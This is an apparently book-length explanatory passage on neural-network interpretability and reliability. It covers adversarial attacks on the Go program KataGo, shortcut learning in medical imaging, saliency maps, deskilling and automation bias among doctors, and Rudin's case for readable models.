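No single percentage covers these results, because each study measures something different.

| Study | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | variation in Stockfish's evaluation that a probe can predict | over 75% |
| Lin and colleagues | variation in each original part's output that its replacement reproduces | over 60% |
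| Sandmann and colleagues | selected forgotten puzzles in which cutting one attention link displaces the winning move | 29.9% |
| Lindsey and colleagues | prompts for which the graph gave satisfying insight | about 25% |

The two highest figures are the least informative about behaviour. The first concerns a human formula that AlphaZero never used. The second measures how closely the replacements copy each part of the network, and copying 60% of an output does not mean explaining 60% of the moves. The third comes from a sample limited to forgotten puzzles in which patching had already detected look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer.

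The figure from Lindsey and colleagues comes closest to measuring how much of a network's behaviour researchers can explain, but it is their own rough estimate, and even a satisfying graph covers only part of the computation behind an answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives more reasons for caution. More than one dictionary of features may fit the same activations, people may label features with what they expect to see, and interventions can put a network into states that never occur in normal use.

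The work is also slow. A researcher studying Claude 3.5 Haiku needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

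## Which failures did good test results hide?

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns mainly by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and by 2022 it was far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that loses to amateurs but won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

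Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and trained a new network in games against it, using only the new network's moves as training data. During its search, the new program queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play the way the new program did. It could not see KataGo's weights. A network with random weights would lose every game against a strong player, so training began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the new program improved.

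This training first produced an opponent that exploited the scoring rules for computer Go. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under those rules. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained a new opponent, which learned to exploit circular groups.

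A group of stones is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, which Go players call eyes, because the other side can't fill both at once. The opponent gets KataGo to build a chain of stones that closes into a loop, while surrounding the loop. KataGo evaluates the loop as safe even when it is about to be captured. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the loop.

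Searching further ahead helped KataGo only a little. The opponent still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo ran a million simulations per move, and 72% of 50 games when it ran ten million. Running ten million would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used circular groups to beat several other leading programs.

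No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. A score of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so the opponent would rank far above KataGo, which ranks far above the amateurs who beat the opponent. Results from ordinary games would also hide the weakness. If a loop arose in one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo lost every such game, its score would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. But KataGo would lose 97% of its games against an opponent that could bring about a loop that often.

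### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had already tried one of them. From December 2022, they started a small share of its self-play games (at first 0.08%) from positions with circular groups. The original attacker soon stopped winning, so Tseng and colleagues trained it further against the improved program.

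They also ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. Finally, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so it might evaluate a large loop one piece at a time, whereas a transformer can compare distant points directly. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

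| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | circular | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | larger circle | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | circular, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | circular, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
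| Nine rounds | circular, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | circular | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones and needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

The defences did make attacks harder. More search cut the separately trained attacker's wins from 81% to 4%. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that it also cut the 65% in the table to 27%. Defending against a fixed attacker was easy. But the circular attacks in the table are variations on one idea, and a person who understands that idea can deal with all of them, while KataGo learned to handle the loops it had seen without learning what they had in common.

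David Wu, who created KataGo, gives a similar explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail when a group loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network gets little training on the exceptions. Wu says that, thanks to examples added by hand, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved because loops can combine with other features of a position in too many ways.

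Self-play can also fail to expose a program's mistakes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested AlphaZero's method on two small games where the researchers could look up the correct result of any position. In some self-play games, the player to move won from a position that should have been lost. This can happen only if the opponent, a copy of the same program, makes a mistake, but the win then trains the value network to rate the original position as good. The result illustrates how an error can survive self-play, but both games are much simpler than Go, so it doesn't prove that KataGo's blind spot arose this way.

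Changing the network can reduce the problem without eliminating it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a small convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The test used 720 games that started from positions already containing a circular group. The attacker, which amateurs can beat, defeated the convolutional network in 70% of them and the mixed one in 24%.

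According to the KataGo training site, the program moved to transformer networks between July and September 2026. The win rates above come from attacks on older networks, so they do not measure how vulnerable the current program is. The change may not have removed the weakness, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was also vulnerable.

Go networks have weaknesses other than circular groups. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a network's guesses with the results of a program that proves whether a group can survive. The network misjudged some rare patterns, including positions where the program proved that the group would live.

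### Networks that recognised the hospital

Moving to a new hospital can also change the cases a diagnostic network is given, even though patients don't try to trick it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the CheXNet design and trained it on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested it on new patients from both institutions and on X-rays from Indiana.

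| Method | Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Network | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Network | NIH only | 0.733 |
| Network | Indiana | 0.815 |
| Ranking by hospital alone | Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.861 |

The last row shows why 0.931 is misleading. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH data. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia but only 20% of those without it. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low score. If we randomly pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the program ranks them correctly 73% of the time (0.91 × 0.80) and ties them 25% of the time. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUC of about 0.86.

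Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. A network can tell hospitals apart by, for example, the small markers that show left and right. It can therefore use the hospital as a shortcut in diagnosis.

Recognising the hospital can't help a network rank patients who all come from the same one, so its scores within each hospital were much lower. The Indiana score was similar to these, so most of the apparent drop from 0.931 to 0.815 probably came from losing the shortcut. The Indiana score is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

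To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets from the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common in both, the trained network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common in one, the network scored higher on its own test set but lower in Indiana, so choosing the network with the better test score would have meant choosing the worse one for a new hospital.

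### COVID-19 and surgical ink

Many early networks for detecting COVID-19 could use an even stronger shortcut. Researchers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any difference between the collections perfectly predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

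DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the X-rays. They swapped the left-and-right markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The networks' estimated odds of COVID-19 rose for the X-ray that received the infected patient's marker and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the X-ray also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections were positioned differently.

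Choosing the X-rays more carefully did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on X-rays that all came from one region of Spain, and these networks did badly on X-rays from elsewhere too.

Julia Winkler and colleagues (2019) found that a commercial network for detecting skin cancer relied on a shortcut. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious spot with purple ink before removing it, so ink may appear more often in training photographs of melanomas than in those of harmless moles. Winkler's group tested the network on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink beside them.

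| Pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink beside the spot | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

When the picture included ink, the number of harmless moles wrongly flagged as melanoma rose from 17 to 58 out of 107. The moles were the same, so differences between patients can't explain the change. The AUC fell by less than 0.05 because the ink raised the scores of melanomas and harmless moles alike, which left much of the ranking intact. A hospital using a fixed threshold would have noticed the false alarms much more than the drop in AUC.

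### Sex in the retina and race in X-rays

Some networks find information in medical images that doctors did not know was there. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google (2018) trained a network on retinal photographs from about 284,000 patients, and it could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors do no better than chance with such photographs.

Researchers have since partly explained how this is possible. Edward Korot and colleagues (2021) found that a similar network was right for 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, which suggests that the fovea carries some of the information. Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) studied pictures of what a network responded to, listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes, and tested them on new photographs. Five held up in two separate tests. For example, male retinas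 had longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic nerve. Ophthalmologists who studied these differences became much better at telling the sexes apart. The differences are real, but they may not be everything the network uses.

How networks recognize race has been harder to explain. Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists know of no way to do this. The researchers tested several obvious explanations, but body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55 and diagnoses gave 0.61. The networks still did well after a filter removed so much detail that people could no longer tell the picture was an X-ray.

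William Lotter (2024) found that changing an X-ray's contrast or the area it covered changed the networks' predictions of race. Some of the signal may therefore come from how hospitals take and process X-rays rather than from the body. When Lotter adjusted for these differences, one network's tendency to miss disease more often in some racial groups shrank. A network that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease, but a single overall test score can't rule out that it does.

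### What saliency maps can show

A saliency map is the usual attempt to show what a network relied on in one picture. The simplest kind uses the same calculus as training, but it asks how the output changes with each pixel instead of with each weight:

saliency of a pixel = size of (change in output / small change in the pixel)

If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score for pneumonia by 0.008, that pixel's saliency is 0.8. If the same change to another pixel lowers the score by 0.001, that pixel's saliency is 0.1. Colouring every pixel by its saliency produces a heat map over the X-ray. Another popular method, Grad-CAM, combines the activations in a late layer into a coarser map.

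A saliency map can look convincing without explaining the network. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects its reasoning should change. Maps made with simple gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those made with guided backpropagation stayed almost the same until the random weights reached the earliest layers. The guided backpropagation maps mostly traced the edges of objects, which people recognise as sensible places to look.

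A map can pass this test and still be inaccurate. Adriel Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared maps from seven methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but every method did worse than a separate group of radiologists, especially when the abnormality was small or had a complicated shape. A map that misses the outline could be a poor description of the network or a correct description of a network that uses the wrong part of the image, and the comparison can't distinguish the two. In either case, a doctor can't rely on the map to find the disease.

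A map also shows where a network is sensitive but not what it detects there. If the map highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to pneumonia or to the machine's brightness setting. DeGrave and colleagues used maps more cautiously. When the maps highlighted the markers and the shoulders, the team swapped or moved those parts and found that the networks relied on them.

### Do newer medical networks still use shortcuts?

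Shortcuts persist, though better data can remove some of them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were each built to detect one particular shortcut. They found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in a widely used public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had compiled. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) calls shortcuts a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic found no COVID-19 imaging networks ready for clinical use. It adds that more data does not necessarily help, since a larger collection with the same flaw teaches the same shortcut.

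A drop in performance does not always mean that a network used a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set its training data came from and 0.67 on the other, which ended almost a year later. The patients, the virus and the treatment could all have changed in that time.

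Newer kinds of model have shown related problems. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and found that they missed disease in women and Black patients more often than radiologists did. The models' activations also contained a lot of information about sex and race, although the study did not prove that this caused the missed diagnoses. In another 2025 study, Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft removed the pictures from medical questions that should have been impossible to answer without them, then gave the questions to general models such as GPT-5. Most of the models still did better than chance, so part of their score on such tests comes from clues in the wording. Those models are over a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

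Good results elsewhere are also possible. Apart from its outdated threshold, Google's mammography program held up well in London.

### What outside testing can catch

Researchers found most of these failures without looking inside a network. Zech and colleagues used X-rays from another state, Winkler's group used ink markings on skin, and Wang and colleagues needed only KataGo's outputs to train their opponent. So one could reasonably argue that the original tests were too narrow and that the remedy is better tests, whether or not anyone can explain the network.

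The reply is strongest when testers can guess what might change. Before using a network, a hospital can try it on its own patients and scanners, as Google did in London. But KataGo had been public since 2019, and many Go players, including professionals, had used it to practise and analyse games, apparently without anyone exploiting its weakness with circular groups. The attackers found that weakness by training a program to search for weaknesses, which goes well beyond testing the network on new ordinary games.

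Outside data can also contain the same shortcut as the training data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a network that partly relies on sex will pass the outside test for the wrong reason. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease, even though the networks kept half of that performance at new hospitals.

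Examining a network's internals has so far been better for investigating known failures than for finding new ones, though it did reveal Leela's discarded winning moves. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed loop and one without. A few groups of units in layer 26 responded very differently to the two positions, and training on circular positions changed the same units. But the researchers knew which positions to compare only because the attack had already revealed where KataGo goes wrong.

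## Have human experts learned from the machines or lost skill to them?

By KataGo's estimate, professional Go players chose only slightly better moves in 2015 than in 1950, but improved sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to assess more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It examined the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from programs.

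In each position, KataGo chose its own best move. It then estimated the player's chance of winning, as a percentage, after that move and after the one the professional played. The quality of the professional's move is

quality = 100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the quality is 97. Shin and colleagues compared moves from before and after superhuman programs arrived, allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. They looked separately at the first new move in each game, the one that made it differ from every earlier game in the collection. The table shows average quality in points, relative to other moves before AI.

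| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

An improvement of 0.6 points is small for one move, but a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so it adds up to about 18 points over the opening.

New moves improved the most. Before AI they were clearly worse than other moves, and afterwards they were almost as good. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game, although a growing record of past games makes that harder. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved play partly by encouraging new ideas. The table supports this only weakly, because each game has just one first new move. That move's extra improvement of about 0.5 points, spread over 60 moves, adds less than 0.01 points to the average. A new move could still help by leading to positions the player handles better, but Shin and colleagues leave open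 whether novelty caused the improvement.

### Memorised moves or better judgement?

Shin and colleagues found evidence that professionals had done more than memorise KataGo's openings. When they excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's, the rest showed a similar improvement. Moves also improved when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendation, which would interrupt a memorised sequence. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games were unique by move 21.

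These tests rule out memorisation of whole openings, but not of parts of them. Go openings consist largely of sequences in separate corners, and a player who has memorised a corner sequence can use it in a game whose full position is new. A player may also remember KataGo's second choice, which counts as a different move but scores almost as well. A similar doubt applies to the four chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles, since they could have matched its moves without learning the idea behind them. Professionals have probably both memorised moves and learned the ideas behind them, but the size of their improvement doesn't show how much of each they did.

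### More complicated games

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, examined what kind of positions professionals play. They measured how far the fights on a board depend on one another. KataGo first estimates who will end up owning each point. The researchers then add a stone at a random empty point, see how the estimates change, and repeat this many times. If the fates of two groups of stones tend to shift together, or in opposite directions, the groups are linked. The strength of a link is

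w = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δ₁Δ₂| × √(E₁E₂) / 19

where d is the distance between the two groups, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the shifts in their expected ownership, and 19 is the width of the board. L is a typical distance that shrinks as the board fills up. E₁ and E₂ are larger for groups that are close to capture. Groups can also have links to contested empty areas, with E defined differently.

The researchers put all the links into a matrix and call its largest eigenvalue strategic tension. It measures how strongly a disturbance can spread from link to link. If four groups form two separate fights, each a link of strength 1, the tension is 1. It rises to 3 when all four groups affect one another with that same strength, and a player can no longer deal with one fight at a time.

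Cerioli and colleagues calculated the tension in about 150 top professional games from each four-year period since 1980. It was fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Positions in recent games are closer to those of strong programs, which have slightly more tension still.

The early start weakens the claim that AI caused the rise. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the first Monte Carlo programs appeared around that time, but those programs played at an amateur level, so professionals had little reason to copy them. AI is a more plausible cause of the later peak.

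Beginners' games have the most tension, because beginners fight over every stone, and tension falls as amateurs improve. High tension is therefore not a sign of skill, and ordinary improvement would not explain the change in professionals' style. But the title's claim that people have learned to *handle* complexity goes further than the evidence. In evenly balanced positions, people still make more errors as fights accumulate towards the late middle of the game, while programs seem to keep their errors low.

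### Lee Sedol's account

Just after the 2016 match, Lee said that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and wonder whether the moves he knew were right (quoted by Shin and colleagues). He was more cheerful in *8 years later* (2024), an essay on Google's blog. He writes that he had thought the match was a casual experiment, expected to win easily, and underestimated the program. He also writes that AlphaGo raised the bar for game records, that teaching is now very different, and that students can learn far more by studying games played by AI.

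Google built AlphaGo and published the essay, which does not mention that Lee retired in 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap at the time that AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated". The two accounts are compatible, because players can learn a great deal from a program even if losing to it leaves a champion with no reason to compete.

### Finding fewer growths without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. Programs help doctors find adenomas by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with a program and 36.7% without one.

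*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without an AI program in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Four Polish centres introduced the program in late 2021 as part of a trial, which switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

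| Period | Program | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | not yet available | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the program fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is unlikely to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the program and became less attentive without it. If so, some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors it had already made worse. In the table, the program appears to raise detection by about 3 points in the second period, but detection was higher still before anyone used it. Zhou replies that it is hard to judge whether trials exaggerated the benefit without knowing whether the doctors in each one had used such a program before.

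Detection was lower in the second period even with the program on (last row), so another possible explanation is that fewer of those patients had adenomas. The mix of patients may have changed because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients, so they could not fully adjust for differences between the two groups.

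In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the busier schedule could have left the doctors tired or short of time. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, though habits can change that quickly. Zhou notes that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

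In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their effort to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This is possible, but the study did not measure those tasks. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as a source of hypotheses and call for proper trials.

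A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one centre for three years after a program was installed in half its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients, half of them examined without the program. Doctors who had high detection rates before the program arrived maintained them in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change. This study was also observational, and one centre may not be typical, but it covers a much longer period. Together the two studies make a large, lasting loss of skill look doubtful. Sánchez also classes the Polish result as a preliminary signal.

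### Following wrong advice

A doctor can keep all her skill and still make mistakes by trusting a program too much. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) with 27 radiologists, who sorted mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists believed an AI program had suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which encouraged trust, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

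| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. That group had only five radiologists, and the wrong category does not always change a patient's treatment. In a later eye-tracking experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the program missed the cancer, and they spent less time looking at the cancer.

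That drop is large, but it affects only the cancers the program misses. Suppose a program misses one cancer in ten. Losing 32 points of sensitivity on those lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which a gain of about 3.6 points on the other nine-tenths would offset. Radiologists can therefore be badly misled by some of the program's errors and still find more cancers overall, as they did in the MASAI trial.

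According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests reducing the problem by displaying the program's confidence level, making doctors feel more accountable for their own decisions, and teaching users how the program reaches its results. Teaching this is difficult when the program's designers don't know either.

### Fifteen minutes with retinal photographs

People can sometimes learn what a network has found without a full explanation of the network. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to teach people to do the same. They showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked which was the man's. The doctors were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. After about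 15 minutes of instruction and practice on the differences the researchers had found, the doctors scored 65.9%.

Thirty-one people with no experience of such photographs did just as well, improving from 52.0% to 66.2%. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older study of people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex, a job that was thought to take years to learn. As with the photographs, the hard part was finding the feature to look for, and beginners matched the professionals once researchers had told them what it was.

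The people learned only part of what networks can do. Their scores can be roughly compared with a network's AUC, because both are based on random pairs. Delavari's network had an AUC of 0.73, and Google's, which trained on about 540 times as many photographs, reached 0.97. The ophthalmologists scored 74% during practice, when the software showed them the right answer after each pair, but did worse once that feedback stopped.

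### How soon an expert learns of a mistake

Go players get feedback of this kind whenever they want it. A professional who distrusts KataGo's move can play the reply she prefers and see within seconds how the program would punish it. She can keep trying replies until she sees why the move works, even though nobody can read the reason from the network's weights. This check can fail. KataGo misjudged circular groups, and testing replies against it would have confirmed the mistake. But she also has to play tournament games without the program, against opponents who will exploit her misunderstandings.

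Doctors mostly use their programs while they work, and their feedback is slower and incomplete. When a doctor removes a growth, a laboratory can soon tell her whether it was an adenoma. If she misses one, she doesn't find out that day. It may never become cancer, or it may become cancer years later and be found by another doctor. Researchers face the same delay. Zhou reports that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on these programs in 2025 because the evidence about cancer and deaths was too uncertain.

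Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule regular sessions of work or simulation with the program off, and measure doctors' results separately with and without it. Real colonoscopies with the program off would keep doctors in practice, but the doctors would not learn which adenomas they had missed. They could learn this from a simulation with recorded cases if someone had already established the right answers.

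## Should a system that outperforms experts be used before anyone can explain it?

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane worked it out in 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for over half a century and are still unsure why it works. In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, cited both drugs to argue that doctors can use a neural network before anyone can explain it. In his view, careful testing matters more than a theory of why something works.

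London adds that plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers hoped would protect them. They developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group. London calls a blanket preference for simpler programs a "lethal prejudice" if they miss more disease than opaque ones.

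He thinks regulators should approve even an accurate program only for tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. They should also require trials against usual care and regular checks afterwards.

One objection is that a patient's result depends on the doctor and the program together. Suppose an opaque program is right in 92% of cases and a readable one in 90%. Suppose also that doctors catch half of the readable program's mistakes but only a tenth of the opaque one's, and never overrule a correct answer. Then 5% of patients get a wrong result with the readable program and 7.2% with the opaque one. This difference would show up in a trial that includes doctors, but not in a comparison of the two programs on stored cases.

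Networks also differ from aspirin. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that many algorithms change as they receive new data, while aspirin's mechanism never changes. They add that aspirin's mechanism is a fact of nature, but how an algorithm works depends on people. Developers could perhaps have built one that doctors can understand.

### Readable models for tables of data

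Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers usually can. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such decisions need models people can read, and that these often lose no accuracy. One of her examples estimates the chance that police will arrest a released prisoner again within three years. People get a point if they had at least two earlier arrests and another if they were 18 to 24 on release, and they lose a point if they were 40 or older. Two more items concern other details of their arrests. The published risks fit the formula

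risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − 1)))

A 22-year-old with three earlier arrests and no other points scores 2, which gives a risk of 73%. This model is a single unit with a sigmoid, like the one that judged spots on the skin, but its weights are whole numbers and most possible factors have a weight of zero. A program chose the weights by minimising

loss + λ × number of factors used

where λ is the price of adding a factor. The program keeps a factor only if it lowers the loss by more than λ. Finding the best whole numbers is much harder than gradient descent, though recent algorithms can do it in minutes for a moderate number of factors.

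Rudin reports that, on data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers per person. If clerks mistyped 1% of them, 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake. But the comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it, and people could probably understand its formula if the owner published it.

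A 2018 credit-scoring contest is better evidence. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation attached, but a readable model predicted loan defaults as well as the black boxes did.

In the best-known medical case, Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) used records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to predict which would die. Their model adds up a separate curve for each measurement, such as age, plus a few curves for pairs of measurements, and doctors can inspect every curve. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest, which nobody can inspect this way.

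The readable model also revealed a dangerous pattern in which asthma seemed to lower the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Suppose 20% of these patients would die without intensive care and 5% with it, while 10% of other patients die. The records would show asthma patients dying at half the rate of other patients, and a hospital that sent them home on that basis would quadruple their death rate.

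London replies that the pattern is correct for predicting who will die under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use the model to decide who needs care without testing it for that. He is right, but the pattern would have improved the model's score in a test on stored records. A trial could have revealed the problem only by withholding care from people who needed it, so reading the model was a much safer check.

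Rudin suspects that readable models often do well because limited data allow many different models to predict about equally well, as Breiman had observed. A large set of good models, she reasons, probably includes a readable one. Her explanation is plausible for tables, where each column already has a meaning. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. London's "lethal prejudice" objection does not apply to this rule, because the rule would never require a hospital to accept a less accurate program.

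### Readable models for images

A single pixel means nothing to a doctor, so short rules about pixels would not help. Rudin's main example for images is the prototype network, which she developed with Chaofan Chen and others. During training, the network picks out parts of training pictures as typical examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of a new picture with these prototypes and calculates

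score for a species = sum of (weight × similarity to each prototype)

The explanation consists of the prototypes and their similarities. Unlike a saliency map, it is part of the calculation that produces the answer. Chen and colleagues tested prototype networks on 200 bird species and found them at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they were built from.

The weak point is the similarity calculation, which uses many convolutional layers that are as hard to interpret as those of any other network. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that changes to an image too faint for people to see could make a prototype network match a bird's stomach to a prototype of a head. A radiologist shown such a match would know that the network rated two patches as similar, but not why.

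Rudin's case is therefore strong for tables of patient data and much weaker for images. Prototype networks make the last step readable but lose a little accuracy, and none of the large mammography studies, including MASAI, tested one. A hospital that insisted on a fully readable program for mammograms would have to give up the programs best supported by evidence.

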